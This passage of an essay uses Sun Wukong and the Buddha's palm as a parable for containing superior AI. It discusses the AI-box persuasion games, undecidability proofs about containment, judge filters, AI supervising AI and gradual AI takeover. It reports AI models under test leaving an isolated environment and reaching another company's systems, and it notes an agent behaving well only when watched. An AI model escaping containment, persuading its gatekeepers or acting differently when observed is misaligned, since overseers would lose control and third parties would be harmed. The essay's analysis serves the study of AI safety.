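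This restrains only an agent that cares what its makers think and can guess what they want. Sun Wukong, shown his own writing on a finger, wanted to jump again. This restraint also spoils the test, because an agent that behaves well in case it is being watched hasn't shown what it would do if it were sure it was alone. By contrast, a closed network connection, if it really is closed, works equally well whether or not the agent knows it is contained.

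## The objection that people are not the Buddha

The main objection to the palm as a model of AI containment is that the Buddha is stronger and wiser than Sun Wukong, whereas people trying to contain a superior agent are by definition less capable than it is. The Buddha also controlled the surroundings, which may matter more than strength, but he still needed his strength when Sun Wukong disputed the result of their bet.

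Other characters in the novel are in a position closer to ours, and they do badly. Heaven's forces catch the monkey once but can't keep him. The story is discouraging for anyone trying to contain an agent more powerful than themselves, because the attempt that finally works is made by the Buddha, who is more powerful than the monkey.

### A prison built by children

In the novel, Sun Wukong is wrong about where the Buddha's palm ends. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype and now funds AI safety research, describes a prison whose builders are the ones mistaken about its limits. In *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a profile in Popular Science's Winter 2018 issue, he compares a confined superintelligence to someone "waking up in a prison built by a bunch of blind 5-year-olds," because a sufficiently smart AI might understand its constraints better than its creators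 do.

The image is a little unfair to the builders, since engineers can learn, hire people to attack their walls, and rebuild the walls afterward. Tallinn also says he could do a lot of damage from a basement with an internet connection, but somebody would have to give him the connection. His point still holds even if the builders aren't blind, because the prisoner only needs to see one gap they have missed.

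Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught theorist whose essays drew Tallinn into the subject, thought the human guard might be the weak point in containing an AI. In 2002 he began testing this on people who were sure they could keep refusing to let one out. Yudkowsky played an AI in a box, and the other person played a gatekeeper with sole power to release it. They chatted privately by text for at least two hours. Yudkowsky couldn't offer the real person a bribe, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release didn't count. The gatekeeper could answer with logic, nonsense or flat refusal, but had to keep talking. If the AI stayed in the box, Yudkowsky paid $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. According to Popular Science, he says he persuaded the gatekeeper in three games out of five. He lost the last two, which he played for much larger stakes, and then stopped.

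Even one such win is good evidence against the claim that no words could move a determined gatekeeper, especially since the "AI" was only a man at a keyboard. But five games can't show how often persuasion would work, and the players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the gatekeepers. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". A later player, Tuxedage, reports one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, so the AI stayed in the box in one of those two games.

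The rules also gave the decision to one person, who could not consult a real committee. A laboratory could require several people to agree, and Yudkowsky suggests that others might try this variant. Tripitaka, the novel's gatekeeper, also decides alone to free Sun Wukong from the mountain. This ends well, but Guanyin had arranged the meeting in advance.

### A proof about harmful programs

A program might guard an AI better than people can, but *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proved that no program can guarantee containment in every case. The argument had appeared earlier in a 2016 preprint with the same title.

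In this argument, a superintelligent machine is a program, R, that receives the state of the world, D, and acts on it according to its calculations. A guard needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly reports whether running R on D would harm people. A second procedure, Control(R, D), stops the program if it would and otherwise lets it run. A guard who stops everything hasn't contained the machine under this definition, because containment includes letting harmless programs run.

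The proof depends on the halting problem, which Alan Turing settled in 1936. Turing showed that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code, running for ever if the procedure predicts that it will stop and stopping otherwise. The procedure would be wrong about that program whatever it predicted.

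Alfonseca and colleagues turn the question about stopping into a question about harm:

1. Take any program T and input I. T has no access to the outside world, so running it can't hurt anyone.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, if T ever stops, carries out an action that harms people.
3. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs for ever.
4. Anyone with a working Harm procedure could apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether T stops. This would solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible, so no such Harm procedure exists.

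Control depends on Harm, so no general procedure for containment exists either. The paper applies this result to superintelligence by assuming that the machine can run any program a computer can run, that the world can supply any input, and that the machine can take at least one harmful action.

The proof doesn't depend on R being intelligent. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) gives the example of a program, only a few lines long, that searches the even numbers for one that isn't the sum of two primes and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. That was still an open problem when he wrote in November 2026, so nobody could certify the program.

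Making the guard more intelligent doesn't help either, since the proof covers any guard whose reasoning a computer could carry out. A Buddha made of software would face the same limit as the Jade Emperor's soldiers, so the paper supports the superiority objection less than its title suggests.

### What a guard can still guarantee

The proof rules out a procedure that works for every program, but an owner can choose which programs to build and run. Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks powerful AI can't be contained, concedes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof succeeds, "but only for arbitrary programs".

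In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) agree that no one can check an arbitrary AI, but argue that engineers can assemble systems from parts and operations already proved safe. Engineers can also add a filter to any model that is certain to finish its calculation. A separate program, called the judge, checks each output before it is released and replaces anything it rejects with a harmless answer prepared in advance, so the filter doesn't need to predict what the model will do.

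The judge is hard to write because somebody has to define harm in code, and a superior agent may find an output that does damage but doesn't count as harmful under that definition. Agents are also a problem because they run a model in a loop, which may never end even if each step does. Melo and colleagues would limit the number of steps, which would also limit what the agent can do.

Alfonseca and colleagues had already considered restricted programs. They say engineers can formally verify software for jobs such as train scheduling, but a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change needs a general programming language and the whole world as its input. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) similarly argues that no verifier can certify a fully general system's behaviour over all its possible inputs. But Alfonseca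 and colleagues also allow that approximate methods might make the error rate very low, though never zero. They add that people run billions of programs on their phones without proof of safety, and are confident for practical purposes that nothing terrible will happen.

One of their examples has since become more encouraging. A busy beaver is a simple computing machine that, for its number of internal states, writes as many marks as possible on a blank tape before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2021 they could still point to about 40 five-state machines that nobody had proved would run for ever. Although the general problem remains impossible to solve, an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case in 2024.

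Pérez-Acle works out what a gatekeeper can do when programs arrive one at a time for approval. Watching a program will reveal any violation of a rule never to open the safe, but only once the safe is open. No set of rules with checkable evidence can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. A time limit makes every case decidable, but for some programs the check takes nearly as long as the limit. He proposes that the gatekeeper use a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none it must refuse, instead of trying to reach a verdict on every program.

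His simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that the hard cases are "adversarial rather than typical". That is reassuring about ordinary software, but less so about a superior agent that can choose which programs to submit. A gatekeeper that refuses everything it can't check still gives such an agent nothing to exploit in the undecidable cases, but the owner loses useful work as a result.

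### A container that did not hold

Real containers can fail for reasons unrelated to the halting problem. Willison (2026) records an example in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI models under test left an isolated environment in July 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had published its own disclosure on 16 July.

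OpenAI owned the test environment but was wrong about where its boundary was, the same mistake Sun Wukong made in the Buddha's palm. OpenAI attributes the models' actions to their attempts to solve the test, so a container can fail even when the agent inside isn't seeking freedom for its own sake. The incident is weaker evidence about the best container a company could build, because OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

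### People as the Jade Emperor

The story looks more hopeful if people are the Jade Emperor, who can't contain Sun Wukong and sends for the Buddha, who can. Proposals to have AI supervise AI follow the same plan. Stuart Armstrong's *Chaining God* (2007), which Alfonseca and colleagues cite, describes a chain of increasingly capable AIs between people and the most powerful one, with each checking the next.

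Feng Ji, who produced the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, writes in his November 2026 essay *后AI时代最重要的问题* ("The most important question of the post-AI era") that the only effective way to stop an "evil AI" from destroying the world is to pour resources into a stronger "good AI".

Nobody in the novel controls the Buddha, so the emperor depends on his choosing to go home after the banquet. The Buddha also stakes the emperor's throne in his bet with Sun Wukong, apparently without asking the emperor. An AI supervisor that nobody controlled might also bargain with things that belong to the people it serves.

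Melo and colleagues describe a technical form of the problem, in which checking everything a finite computer might do would take a much bigger computer, which would need a still bigger one to check it, and so on. A stronger supervisor is therefore itself a stronger system that people have to worry about. The regress matters less if the supervisor can be weaker than the system it watches, as in the AI control experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or if it has a much narrower job.

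Hugging Face was in something like the Jade Emperor's position during the July break-in. Southern Window (南风窗), a Chinese magazine, reports that the company first asked a leading American AI company's model to help analyse the attack, but couldn't get its requests through. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on its own hardware and stopped the attack. Hugging Face controlled the machines that GLM-5.2 ran on, while the Jade Emperor had no comparable control over the Buddha. The magazine's account doesn't suggest that GLM-5.2 was stronger than the attackers, though helping to stop one attack is a much smaller job than holding a superior agent indefinitely.

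### People as the monkey

A bleaker reading makes people the monkey and AI the palm. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue (2026) describe a similar reversal, though without the palm, in *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构* ("Reconstructing AI governance in the face of reverse value alignment"). Value alignment means making an AI system act according to human values. In what they call reverse value alignment, people begin to adjust their values to AI.

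Sun and Wang, who work at Southeast University in Nanjing, divide the process into three stages. In the first, "value deception", a system appears to share human values, companies advertise it as ethical, and people accept the parts they can't inspect. In the second, people hand over some of their authority to judge. They consult AI on moral questions and learn to phrase their thoughts to suit it. In the third, "reverse colonisation", society gives priority to whatever resembles the machine's way of thinking and neglects what can't be calculated. They compare this to Hegel's master and slave, in which the master keeps the title but comes to depend on the slave. They add that AI need not start any of this deliberately.

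Their remedy is to treat people and AI as two subjects in balance, and to give AI a body and a finite life so that it has more in common with us. The finite life includes limits on its running time, abilities, computing resources and social influence. The limits are sensible, but they look a lot like containment, and only the AI has to accept them even though the two subjects are supposed to be equal.

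Sun and Wang argue philosophically and don't measure how much anyone's values have changed. People also learned to write tersely for telegrams without changing their values. The parable fits the argument only loosely too, because crossing the Buddha's palm never changes what Sun Wukong wants.

Feng's essay comes closer, with what he calls an outrageous claim that AI may have been gradually taking control of the world for four years. 凤凰网科技's *冯骥发8000字长文谈AI* (2026) summarises this as control through self-interest and competition, without the violence of science fiction. Feng himself compares AI to a parasite that alters its host's sense of reward until the host willingly feeds it, an image IT之家 reproduces in its press report. People buy the electricity, make the chips and build the data centres, and get finished work from AI as an immediate reward.

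In the same passage Feng says that people may still hold the pen that signs the decision, but AI has already marked out what they see first and which options they choose between. The palm fits this point better than the parasite does, though Feng doesn't make the comparison there. Sun Wukong also held a pen and chose the pillar and the wording himself, but the pillar he signed was the Buddha's finger.

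Feng presents the idea as a hypothesis that came up over a meal with a colleague, and he had AI condense the main points. It is hard to say what evidence would distinguish what he describes from ordinary dependence on a useful technology. The Buddha also knows what he is doing, whereas Feng's account begins before AI is self-aware and relies heavily on rivalry between companies. If a business can't stop using AI because its competitors won't stop, it is at least partly trapped by its competitors.

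### Capability and ownership

The two sides disagree about whether the holder must be more capable than the agent or need only own the agent's surroundings. People who favour the palm can point out that unplugging a cable works as well against a highly capable agent as against a weak one. Tallinn and Yudkowsky would answer that owners rely on flawed software and on staff who can be persuaded, and that a superior agent may be better than the owner at finding the weaknesses in both.

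Whether an owner needs the Buddha's abilities probably depends on what they want from the agent. An owner who only wants it to stay put may not need them, since keeping a cable unplugged takes very little ability. Acting on the agent's best ideas is much harder, because the owner must judge, for example, whether its design for a new drug is safe, and a filter can't supply understanding that its makers lack.

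They also disagree about whether ownership lasts as AI becomes more capable. A more capable agent may find more of a container's existing flaws, so a container that held last year's model could fail to hold this year's even if nobody has changed it. The owner can use better AI to find and fix those flaws first, provided the owner can trust that AI.

Feng worries that an owner could keep every right over the machines but become unable to exercise those rights in practice. Once electricity grids, finance and people's livelihoods depend on AI, he writes, shutting it down would be like a host cutting off its own breath. The Buddha did not have this problem when he buried Sun Wukong, because nothing in Heaven depended on the monkey.
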